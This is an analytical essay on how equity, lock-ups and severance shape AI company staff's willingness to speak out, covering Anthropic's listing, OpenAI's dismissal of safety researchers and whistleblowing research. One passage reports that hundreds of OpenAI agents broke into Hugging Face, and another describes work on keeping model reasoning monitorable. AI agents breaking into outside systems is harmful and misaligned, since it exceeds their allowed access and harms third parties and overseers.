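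So equity doesn't keep everyone quiet, but Hubinger and Marks were describing a danger that AI companies' own leaders acknowledge. An employee would take a much bigger risk by revealing that a company had broken a specific safety commitment, and Hubinger and Marks's example is weak evidence of whether anyone would do that.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Many of them must have held shares in companies that profit from developing AI quickly. But a slowdown that applied to every company wouldn't put any one of them behind its rivals, so employees stood to lose much less by signing than by resigning.

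Departure dates would be better evidence of whether equity keeps people in their jobs. If staff wait for their shares, resignations should dip in the weeks before a cliff or a share sale and jump just afterwards. OpenAI's removal of its cliff allows a useful comparison, because the bunching around the cliff should disappear among new hires. The companies have these records but don't appear to have published them. Without them, outsiders mostly hear about people like Coxon who leave early and publicly, rather than researchers with the same worries who stay two more months to collect their shares and then leave quietly.

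### What staff held when Anthropic listed

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options had a combined intrinsic value (the holders' paper gains) of $98.2 billion, as IBTimes UK reports from the registration statement. Holders could already exercise the options behind $50.1 billion of this, and the other $48.1 billion had yet to vest.

By the end of September the total had grown to $119 billion, and the vested portion had risen from 51% to 61%. At the listing price of $83, the same options would have been worth about $142 billion to their holders. Their average exercise price was about $3, so most were probably granted in 2025 or earlier.

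Newer staff are more likely to hold RSUs, which are harder to value from the accounts. At the end of June, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of RSU costs still to record, over an average of about 2.1 years. This figure understates what staff stood to lose, because accountants generally value RSUs at the share price on the grant date. The 1.03 billion RSUs outstanding in September would have been worth about $85 billion at $83 each, although some had already met the service condition.

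Anthropic's rapid hiring probably matters more than any of these totals. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of its 5,300 staff in September 2026 had worked there for less than 21 months. On a four-year schedule, more than half of each of these employees' joining grants had yet to vest.

The share price rose enormously over the same period. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German stock-market article, lists the price per share investors paid in each funding round, adjusted for a share split in September. The table uses those prices to follow hypothetical employees who each received RSUs worth $1 million when they joined, vesting over 48 months. It ignores tax and any later grants.

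| Joined | Share price then | Vested by November 2026, at $83 | Unvested, at $83 | Value of each further month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | $3.00 | $19.0 million | $8.6 million | $576,000 |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $6.2 million | $8.6 million | $308,000 |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $1.7 million | $4.2 million | $123,000 |
| February 2026 | $25.91 | $0.6 million | $2.6 million | $67,000 |
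| May 2026 | $58.90 | $0.2 million | $1.2 million | $29,000 |

Each of these people joined expecting about $21,000 a month in equity. The one who joined in March 2025 now earns nearly 15 times that, and another employer would have to make an exceptionally large offer to match it.

### When staff can sell

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Only the seven co-founders sold shares in the offering, according to *Anthropic IPO* (Bercea, 2026), a guide on the finance site Financer.com that draws on the final prospectus. Everyone else had to sell on the open market, within the limits of the lock-up.

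The lock-up ends in stages. On the first trading day, current and former staff, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares. That was up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the listing price, or more than five times what holders sold in the April tender offer.

Staff can sell the next 35% after Anthropic publishes its annual results for 2026, as IBTimes UK reports. The schedule in the preliminary prospectus, which Financial Express sets out in full, has a large release of shares on the second full trading day after those results, and the final prospectus has one at the same stage. Mint instead reports that staff can sell after the first quarterly results, early in 2027. It is probably describing the same event, since the annual results should be the first that Anthropic publishes after listing. The results for the first quarter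 of 2027 come later and trigger a separate release.

| When | What staff can sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 10% |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | Up to a further 35% |
| After the first-quarter 2027 results, or by 17 May 2027 at the latest | Whatever is still locked |

Under the full schedule, up to 303 million shares also become sellable on each of 15 December and 5 January, and up to 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026) links the December release to holders of less than 0.5% of the company, which could include employees. But Mint describes only two early selling opportunities for staff, so these releases are probably mainly for outside investors. The founders must wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

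After the two early opportunities to sell, most employees will have to use a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The plan is named after a US rule that gives people a defence against insider-trading charges if they arranged the sale before learning inside information. Companies usually require these plans only for senior executives and some finance and legal staff, and let everyone else sell during set periods after each results announcement, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*.

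The stricter rule also benefits staff. Executives can tell employees more if they can't trade on what they hear at work, Teresa Greenip, a wealth adviser with clients at Anthropic, told Business Insider, according to Mint. That openness could be worth some inconvenience for safety researchers, who need to know what the company plans to release and when.

Using a plan is still quite inconvenient, though. Greenip said employees can set one up only in a five-day window around quarterly results. US rules then require a wait of at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. If the company publishes its first-quarter results on 5 May 2027, an employee who sets up a plan that week could sell from early July. One who misses the window might have to wait until October. While waiting, the employee has a reason not to say anything that could lower the share price,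 although one person's criticism is unlikely to have much effect on the price of a company worth over $1 trillion.

Safety staff may also find it harder than most colleagues to set up a plan, because a plan doesn't protect someone who already has important inside information. A researcher who knows about an unpublished security breach or a failed safety test could have such information.

The lock-up and the trading plans give staff little reason to stay. The lock-up also covers former employees, so staff who resign don't have to wait longer to sell. Mint describes the trading-plan rule as one for employees. If it doesn't apply to people who have left, resigning could make selling easier, within the limits of insider-trading law.

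### Does being able to sell make it easier to leave?

Being able to sell shares helps most with paying the bills. The invented researcher from the earlier example has $1.5 million in vested shares after 18 months and a salary of $25,000 a month. Under Anthropic's lock-up, and with a flat share price, the researcher could sell $150,000 of shares on the first trading day and another $525,000 after the annual results. Together, those sales would replace 27 months of salary before tax, which is plenty of time to find a job at a university or a charity.

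OpenAI's listing has slipped towards 2027, so its staff don't have this option yet and still depend on share sales that the company arranges. Those sales have been larger than Anthropic's, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). But a researcher who wants to leave between sales can't know when the next one will happen or what its terms will be.

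However, employees don't always sell when they can. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion of shares in Anthropic's April tender offer, but holders sold only about $4.66 billion because employees were keeping shares for the listing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the newsletter Ben's Bites. Employees had learned to wait from the 2025 buyback, in which someone who sold the maximum of $2 million, at about $5.61 a share, gave up shares that would have been worth nearly $30 million at the listing. Employees who keep their shares still gain or lose money as the company's value changes, which may affect what they say about it.

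Employees who can sell their vested shares still lose their unvested ones if they leave. Whether that loss keeps someone in the job depends partly on how much they already have. The employees in the table who joined in February 2024 and March 2025 would each forfeit about $8.6 million by leaving at the listing. Staying to the end of the schedule would increase the earlier employee's wealth by 45%, from $19.0 million to $27.7 million, and more than double the later one's, from $6.2 million to $14.8 million. The employee who joined in May 2026 would forfeit only $1.2 million by leaving, but could have eight times as much as now by staying.

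Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth matters about equally to a person. On that assumption, the newest employee has the most to gain by staying, even though the sum at stake is the smallest. A rising share price also makes leaving harder for all three, until company shares make up nearly all of their wealth. After that, a further rise increases what they would keep and what they would lose by leaving in the same proportion.

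The assumption doesn't hold for everyone. Some people mainly want enough money to stop worrying about work, and a high share price could let them leave as soon as they can sell. With $6.2 million vested, the person who joined in March 2025 may well feel able to leave.

Others plan to give most of their money away, and the pressure on them to stay may never fade. A charity can do nearly as much with a donor's twentieth million as with the first, so these researchers have a reason to stay however rich they are. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, although the pledges aren't binding. This way of thinking is fairly common among people who worry about AI risk, so it could keep some of the most worried staff in their jobs. Paying safety staff in cash would make their pay independent of the share price but wouldn't remove this reason to keep earning.

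The changes OpenAI and xAI made to their vesting cliffs help only people in their first year. They also make it a little harder to leave with no stake, as Coxon did, because someone who resigns from OpenAI after four months now keeps some shares and would have to give them away to have none.

These sums can change quickly with Anthropic's share price, which has already fallen sharply. The first trade was at $111.50, and on 24 November the shares closed below $83 for the first time, according to finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026). The next day they traded as low as $73.85. At that price, the employee who joined in March 2025 would still have $7.7 million unvested, and the shares would have to fall more than 90% from the listing price before the grant returned to its value on joining. Someone who received RSUs at $83 would hold a grant worth less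 than when they received it, and could leave for an equally large grant elsewhere without losing anything.

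## What has happened to safety staff who were dismissed?

Staff who resign can wait until after their next vesting date or share sale. When a company dismisses someone, it picks the date, and the employee normally loses all unvested equity that day. If the company also alleges misconduct, the employee may lose any severance too, and will find it harder to prove that the dismissal was a punishment for speaking up.

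OpenAI has made accusations of this kind in at least three disputed cases since 2024. In the largest, around 1 October 2026, the company dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They deny sharing anything confidential, and Balesni says the stated reason for the dismissals was a pretext.

### What the researchers had been working on

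Many current AI models reason in writing before they answer. Researchers can read this text, called the chain of thought, to check what a model is planning. A model designed to write down less of its reasoning might be more capable, but people could check less of that reasoning. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper urging companies to keep the reasoning readable. Wang was a co-author.

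This cause brought Balesni into contact with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed their proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

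Korbak dealt with Greenblatt on a different project. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, do a limited investigation, and made Korbak its technical contact. METR then hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He had also complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access, while the head of research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

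Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. She had signed the July letter from AI company staff that called for tools to slow automated AI development.

### From the leak inquiry to the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks, the company told staff that it was investigating a leak.

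Its security team called in several employees and asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages. Greenblatt and the researchers deny leaking anything to The Information.

Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They are common, and they make it harder for a thief or a foreign government to read old conversations. But they destroy the best evidence in a leak inquiry. An innocent employee can't show what a deleted message said, and the employer can't rule out that it contained a secret.

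A week later, OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that a security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on 1 October. OpenAI said that day, without naming anyone, that three individuals had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said it looked like OpenAI was firing whistleblowers (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*).

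The researchers said nothing publicly for a week, then published a four-page letter on 8 October. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that TechCrunch described the letter as addressed to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies, and CNBC described it as addressed to board members and safety committees. In the letter, they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outside researchers. None of these recommendations would have restored the dismissed researchers' jobs or recovered any money for them.

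OpenAI replied on 9 October that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that it would continue to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It also agreed with the letter about monitoring models. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints the statement in full.

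Later that month, twenty House Democrats pressed Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They were in the minority party and couldn't force the company to answer.

### What OpenAI told each researcher

All three say that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. The table gives what each remembers hearing. It draws on their interviews and posts, as reported by Hindustan Times, Forlini and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

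| | Reason the researcher remembers | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or when | It had not approved Signal, but using Signal was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property | All three broke rules more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators |
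| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and opened a sensitive email by mistake, which she reported | The access itself was not the problem |

Korbak's account and OpenAI's conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI didn't link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Fortune, but it told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the mishandling of information went beyond the work with outside evaluators. This suggests that the mishandling included that work. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and METR had hired Greenblatt, so their conversations could have been proper even if using the app broke a rule. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI normally dismisses people for using the wrong app.

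Wang's case is harder to reconcile. If OpenAI didn't object to her access to the inbox, it presumably objected to how she used it. She says she didn't share the email's contents, and OpenAI hasn't said publicly what else it objected to. Her stated offence has no obvious connection to METR, Greenblatt or the story about Astra.

Investigators who go through enough phones and access records will find breaches unrelated to the leak they are investigating. This could innocently explain why one OpenAI leak inquiry produced different charges against three well-known safety advocates, though the pattern may look suspicious. It also means a company could find a real breach by almost anyone it chose to examine closely, so how OpenAI chose whom to investigate matters nearly as much as what it found.

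### How to tell a rule breach from a pretext

An employer can use a real breach of its rules as a pretext for dismissing someone. Suppose it usually gives staff a warning for using an unapproved app, but dismisses one of them for criticising the company and gives the app as the reason.

Several records that probably exist could separate the two accounts:

- The message authorising Balesni to talk to Greenblatt, and the version of the proposal that he sent.
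- Wang's request for the company to remove her access, which she dates to nearly a year before the dismissal, and the log of emails she opened.
- The investigators' findings, if they name a document, a recipient and a date.
- Managers' messages about the researchers from before the leak inquiry, which might show that someone already wanted them gone.

It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees. Suppose ten employees had used Signal to talk to outside researchers, and OpenAI dismissed only the three who had pressed it hardest on safety. The chance of picking exactly those three at random would be 1 in 120. A real comparison would be less striking, since people who campaign on safety may also talk to outsiders more often and about more sensitive subjects. OpenAI questioned other employees in the same inquiry, but it hasn't said whether any of them broke rules and kept their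 jobs.

Some of the public evidence favours OpenAI. The company had tolerated much open criticism from these researchers. While still employed, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Zvi Mowshowitz collects these posts in his newsletter, thezvi. A company determined to silence them would arguably have acted sooner. OpenAI also repeated its claim of a serious breach after the researchers had told their side, and inventing such a breach would be risky if a court might later see the file.

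The dismissed researchers have given specific accounts that OpenAI could contradict with documents, but OpenAI has mostly answered in general terms. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they say they worked within the norms of the time and talked to board members and top executives about their outside contacts. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the researchers with specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't, and there is no public sign that it has.

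Korbak accepts that he used Signal, and OpenAI says it hadn't approved the app, so he probably broke some of its rules. No public evidence shows that confidential information reached anyone unauthorized to have it. Unless OpenAI has stronger evidence than it has described, dismissal looks severe, especially from an employer that says it forgives good-faith mistakes.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

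OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 raised the same question about severity. He worked on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. Early reports didn't make clear what either was accused of leaking.

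Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers. He had also written a memo about OpenAI's security and taken his concerns to the board. By his account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him the memo was the reason it was dismissing him instead of just warning him. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* compares his case with the 2026 dismissals.

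If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, he lost his job for raising a security concern, not for sharing the document. But the account is his alone, and he had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a whistleblower.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that OpenAI staff had warned its leaders and board about lax security controls since before late 2022. This makes it more likely that the security problem he raised in his memo was real, though it doesn't explain why OpenAI dismissed him.

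Press reports of the dismissal don't give his exit terms. He left a month before OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel vested units, but the withdrawal covered former staff too, so he should have kept any that had vested.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

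OpenAI reportedly fired a policy executive who had opposed its chatbot's "adult mode". Its stated reason was a male colleague's accusation of sex discrimination, not a leak of confidential information. She told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", according to *OpenAI policy exec who opposed chatbot's "adult mode" reportedly fired* (Ropek, 2026). In the quoted denial, she doesn't claim that OpenAI dismissed her for opposing the feature. That may have been the reason, but a senior policy executive objects to many product decisions, so an earlier disagreement is weak evidence of a motive.

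No report gives her exit terms. If her contract promised severance, as executives' contracts often do, it may well have excluded dismissal for discrimination. She may therefore have had more severance to lose than Korbak, Balesni or Wang.

### Why a company may not be able to explain itself

Beiermeister's case is even harder for outsiders to judge than the researchers' cases, but OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. An employer that publishes the evidence in a discrimination complaint exposes the person who complained and any witnesses, and it risks a defamation claim if it gets a detail wrong.

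Explaining a dismissal for leaking can do the same damage as the leak. If OpenAI said that an employee had revealed a particular feature of Astra's design, it would confirm to competitors that the feature exists. It might also reveal how its security team detects leaks, which would help the next leaker avoid detection.

OpenAI faces serious threats. On 13 October, the US Justice Department said that federal agents had arrested one of the company's engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Nothing connects the safety researchers to that case, but it shows why a company might react strongly to unapproved channels, even when the people using them mean well.

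Mowshowitz suggests that OpenAI may also have learned from Aschenbrenner's case to say less about why it dismisses people. The company apparently told him exactly why it was dismissing him, and he repeated it in public, which made OpenAI look worse.

These are good reasons not to publish the evidence, but they don't explain why OpenAI couldn't have given the researchers a written reason in private. The researchers already know whatever they are accused of leaking, so telling them which document or conversation was at issue would reveal very little. OpenAI was probably being legally cautious, since US law generally doesn't require employers to give reasons for a dismissal, and a written reason can become evidence in a lawsuit. Such caution is sensible for a company's lawyers, but it leaves the employee without a precise accusation to answer.

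### What a finding of misconduct costs

By late November 2026, no published report had described a lawsuit by Korbak, Balesni or Wang, or what had happened to their severance or equity.

Korbak and Balesni joined OpenAI in 2025 at the earliest, so they had worked there for at most 21 months. If their joining grants vested evenly over four years, at least 56% would have been unvested, and they would normally have lost that part whatever the reason for the dismissal. Under OpenAI's 2024 promise, they should have kept the vested part.

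A finding of misconduct mostly affects severance. If a contract promises severance unless the dismissal is for cause, the finding cancels that promise. Without such a promise, a company that has just accused someone of a breach of trust is less likely to offer any severance. The hypothetical researcher in the earlier example, dismissed after 18 months, would lose $2.5 million of unvested equity with or without the finding. The finding would cost the researcher a further $75,000 in severance, and could cost much more if they held vested options that lapse on dismissal for cause.

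Someone who gets no severance has no payment to lose by speaking out. The three former OpenAI researchers were still publicly criticising the company in late November, which suggests they had not recently signed a non-disparagement clause. This is consistent with OpenAI's promise to remove such clauses from its standard exit papers.

The finding can do more harm in court. In a typical US retaliation case, the employee has to show that they made a legally protected report and that it contributed to the dismissal. The employer can respond that it would have dismissed the employee for misconduct anyway. Statutes differ in how much each side has to prove, but a documented breach makes that defense much easier to establish. The defense is most convincing if the employer recorded the breach before the employee raised any concern and has dismissed other employees for the same thing when they had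 not raised concerns.

Without a written reason, the researchers have no fixed accusation to disprove, and OpenAI could rely on conduct they have never heard about. But courts tend to distrust explanations that change or arrive late. If OpenAI later gave a reason quite different from what it said in those meetings, the researchers could use the difference as evidence of pretext.

Even if they are right about OpenAI's motive, they would also have to show that the law protects what they did. Arguing for a safer model design, or talking to an evaluator as part of the job, isn't necessarily a report of wrongdoing.

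### Did colleagues become afraid to speak?

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that he was hearing from colleagues who were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The researchers said much the same in their letter, and Wang wrote that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, warned staff at all AI companies that they could lose their jobs at any moment.

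This evidence is second-hand and comes mainly from people in a dispute with the company, who may have heard most from colleagues who sympathised with them. No current employee has publicly confirmed being afraid, though a frightened employee probably wouldn't. Mowshowitz noticed that nobody at OpenAI was commenting on the dismissals, but people also stay quiet when they don't know the facts or when lawyers have told them to. Forlini describes continuing controversy among staff, so they were still discussing the dismissals with each other.

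Even so, there is good reason to expect some fear, whichever account is true. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the researchers did, and if it hasn't told staff either, they can't be sure how to avoid doing the same. A cautious employee will then avoid talking to outside researchers at all, even when the company would have allowed it. The letter asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety groups, which would reduce this problem without revealing anything about the case.

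Unvested equity gives staff more reason to be cautious. Suppose the invented researcher, with $2.5 million unvested, used to think that a frank conversation with an outside evaluator carried a 0.1% risk of dismissal. The expected cost was $2,500. If the events of October raise that estimate to 2%, the expected cost rises to $50,000, and the researcher gains nothing personally from the conversation.

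An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence, as would counts of the concerns staff raised and their contacts with outside evaluators before and after October. OpenAI could collect this data but doesn't appear to have published any.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November. But Mowshowitz reports, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messaging system and that the company limits which staff they can talk to. An employee with a concern may therefore not be allowed to talk to them. One of the evaluators, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. All three former employees said the arrangements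 fell short of what Altman had promised.

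## Does money change whether employees report wrongdoing?

A researcher with $2.5 million in unvested shares has a good reason to keep quiet, but might still report wrongdoing. AI companies have published no records on this, so the best evidence comes from other industries, where economists have compared employees who had more or less to lose by reporting.

### What moved thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied past whistleblowers to advise governments on a reporting office for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. They spent about 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, working mainly from interviews and press reports. Where the sources left some cases unclear, the table gives a range, counting those cases as "no" for the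 lower figure and "yes" for the upper.

| | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Worried about retaliation | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act on the report | 40–83% |
| Worried about losing social standing | 47–77% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

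Money looks like a minor motive here, but only four of the 30 used a formal process that could have paid them. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what people would do if they were offered a reward.

A bigger problem is that all 30 people in the sample reported wrongdoing successfully. The researchers looked for information about colleagues who stayed silent but found too little to publish. If 87% of those colleagues also had moral qualms, conscience wouldn't explain why some people reported and others didn't, but financial pressure, such as a mortgage, might. The sample also leans towards famous cases, which probably explains why only 13% of these whistleblowers sought anonymity.

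Surveys can reach people who saw wrongdoing but didn't report it. CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* summarises a 2011 survey of US workers in which 45% had seen wrongdoing at work and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who didn't report it, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason, which is about 7% of all workers. The survey is old, and people may prefer to blame fear than to admit they didn't care much.

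Of the workers who reported wrongdoing, 22% said they had suffered retaliation, about a third of the rate among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers. Most reports at work presumably go to a manager and concern something fairly minor. A safety researcher's risk of retaliation is probably closer to 22% if they object in an internal meeting, and closer to the higher rate if they take documents to a regulator or a newspaper.

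### Do stock options keep staff quiet?

If a company is inflating its profits, its share price is probably too high, and an employee who exposes the fraud will bring the price down. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the revelation of a fraud. A fall of that size can wipe out an employee's paper gain on options. For example, an option to buy at $50 has a paper gain of $10 when the share trades at $60, but a 20% fall takes the share to $48 and eliminates that gain.

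A dishonest company could therefore discourage reports by giving ordinary staff more stock options. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) tested this on companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting their finances. It covered 784 cases at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011 and used other large US companies as a control group, according to *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (Athens CEO, 2016).

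The companies issued 14% more options during periods of alleged misreporting, Fortune (2017) reported. Options for ordinary staff averaged 2.49% of total shares at the misreporting companies and 1.62% at the control companies, according to the trade magazine CFO. Call and colleagues also found that misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

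This evidence fits the idea that options discourage employees from reporting, but it also fits other explanations. A company that overstates its profits may be short of cash and pay people in options instead. Fast-growing companies may both grant more options and be more tempted to misreport. And a company that faces no whistleblower may have hidden the fraud better. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, the accounting scholar Richard Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. He seems right, because companies did not assign the options at random and nobody observed an employee deciding to keep quiet because of them.

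Options may also draw staff into the misconduct. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies tended to manage their earnings more when ordinary staff received more of their pay in options. The companies did this by changing business decisions, such as delaying spending to meet a profit target, rather than by adjusting the accounts. The link was weaker at companies under closer monitoring. The researchers concluded that neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the pattern. This makes these two innocent explanations for Call and colleagues' result a little less likely, though the two papers measure different behaviour.

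There is also a reasonable argument that equity should encourage reporting. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the reasoning that shareholders do best in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it gets out of control, so staff who own shares should want to stop it early. Dyck and colleagues found no sign of this. They counted employees among the people with a financial stake in exposing fraud if average option holdings at their company were above $6,699 per employee, which put the company in the top quarter. Having a financial stake still didn't help predict who had exposed each fraud.

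Results from companies where a few thousand dollars counted as a large holding may not apply well to people with millions. OpenAI's average stock-based pay in 2025 was more than 200 times that threshold, before adjusting for inflation.

### Softening the loss of a job

The most useful evidence on whether severance affects reporting comes from studies of unemployment benefits, which also replace some of the income that a dismissed employee loses. If people keep quiet partly because they can't afford to lose their jobs, higher benefits should lead to more reports.

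Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in US unemployment benefits to test whether money affects reporting. After an increase, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. We would expect this pattern if the benefits worked by making dismissal less frightening.

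*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a seminar abstract of the same research, estimates that complaints would rise by 36.9% if a law completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs. This figure extrapolates from changes in benefits to a much stronger protection that nobody has tried, and it doesn't appear in the summary Harvard published in December 2020. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the number. The abstract also reports that the research ruled out an alternative explanation, that higher benefits had made workplaces less safe.

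Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, found a similar pattern after North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance following the recession of 2007 to 2009. They could not count the victims who stayed silent, so they looked at the quality of the complaints that people still made. If reporting becomes riskier, people with weaker evidence should stop reporting first, and a larger share of the remaining complaints should succeed.

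Suppose 100 people complain and 20 win. If 25 of the people who would have lost now stay silent, 20 of 75 win, and the success rate rises by a third, from 20% to about 27%. These numbers are invented, but the rise is close to the actual estimate, which is that complaints became more than 30% more selective after the cut.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale when jobs became scarcer. Dahl and Knepper report that for each percentage point that unemployment rose in an industry and state, the share of complaints that the federal regulator judged to have merit grew by 0.5% to 0.7%. The effect was larger in industries that employed more men and at workplaces with more male managers. These figures come from the working paper, a version of which the American Economic Review published in March 2026.

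The method is indirect because it infers employees' silence from a success rate, and a change in how the regulator judged cases would produce much the same result. Still, two teams that studied different kinds of misconduct and opposite changes in benefits both found that people report more when they can better afford to lose their jobs. I would give less weight to the stock-option research.

However, the state pays unemployment benefits without asking for silence, while an employer can usually choose whether to offer severance and may ask for silence in return, as Anthropic did with Neel Nanda. Severance would work like the benefits in these studies only if the company promised it in advance and couldn't withdraw it because of a report.

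### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Of the frauds revealed by someone other than the company's management or board, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group, and the Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 7%.

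In health care, however, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The authors attribute the difference to money. The US government buys a great deal of health care, and the False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Three employees in the sample whose suits had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. They waited five to ten years, so even a large reward may come too late to cover living costs after a dismissal.

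Health care workers may also feel more responsible for the public, or see more of what their managers do. The difference remained when the study tested these explanations by comparing other regulated industries and accounting for how many layers of management companies had. But the sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers, so a few cases could change the result noticeably.

Ten of the 27 whistleblowers concealed their identities. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 said their employers had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. According to the authors, many said they wouldn't blow the whistle again. These people had decided that reporting was worth the risk, so the risk may have been even greater for those who stayed silent.

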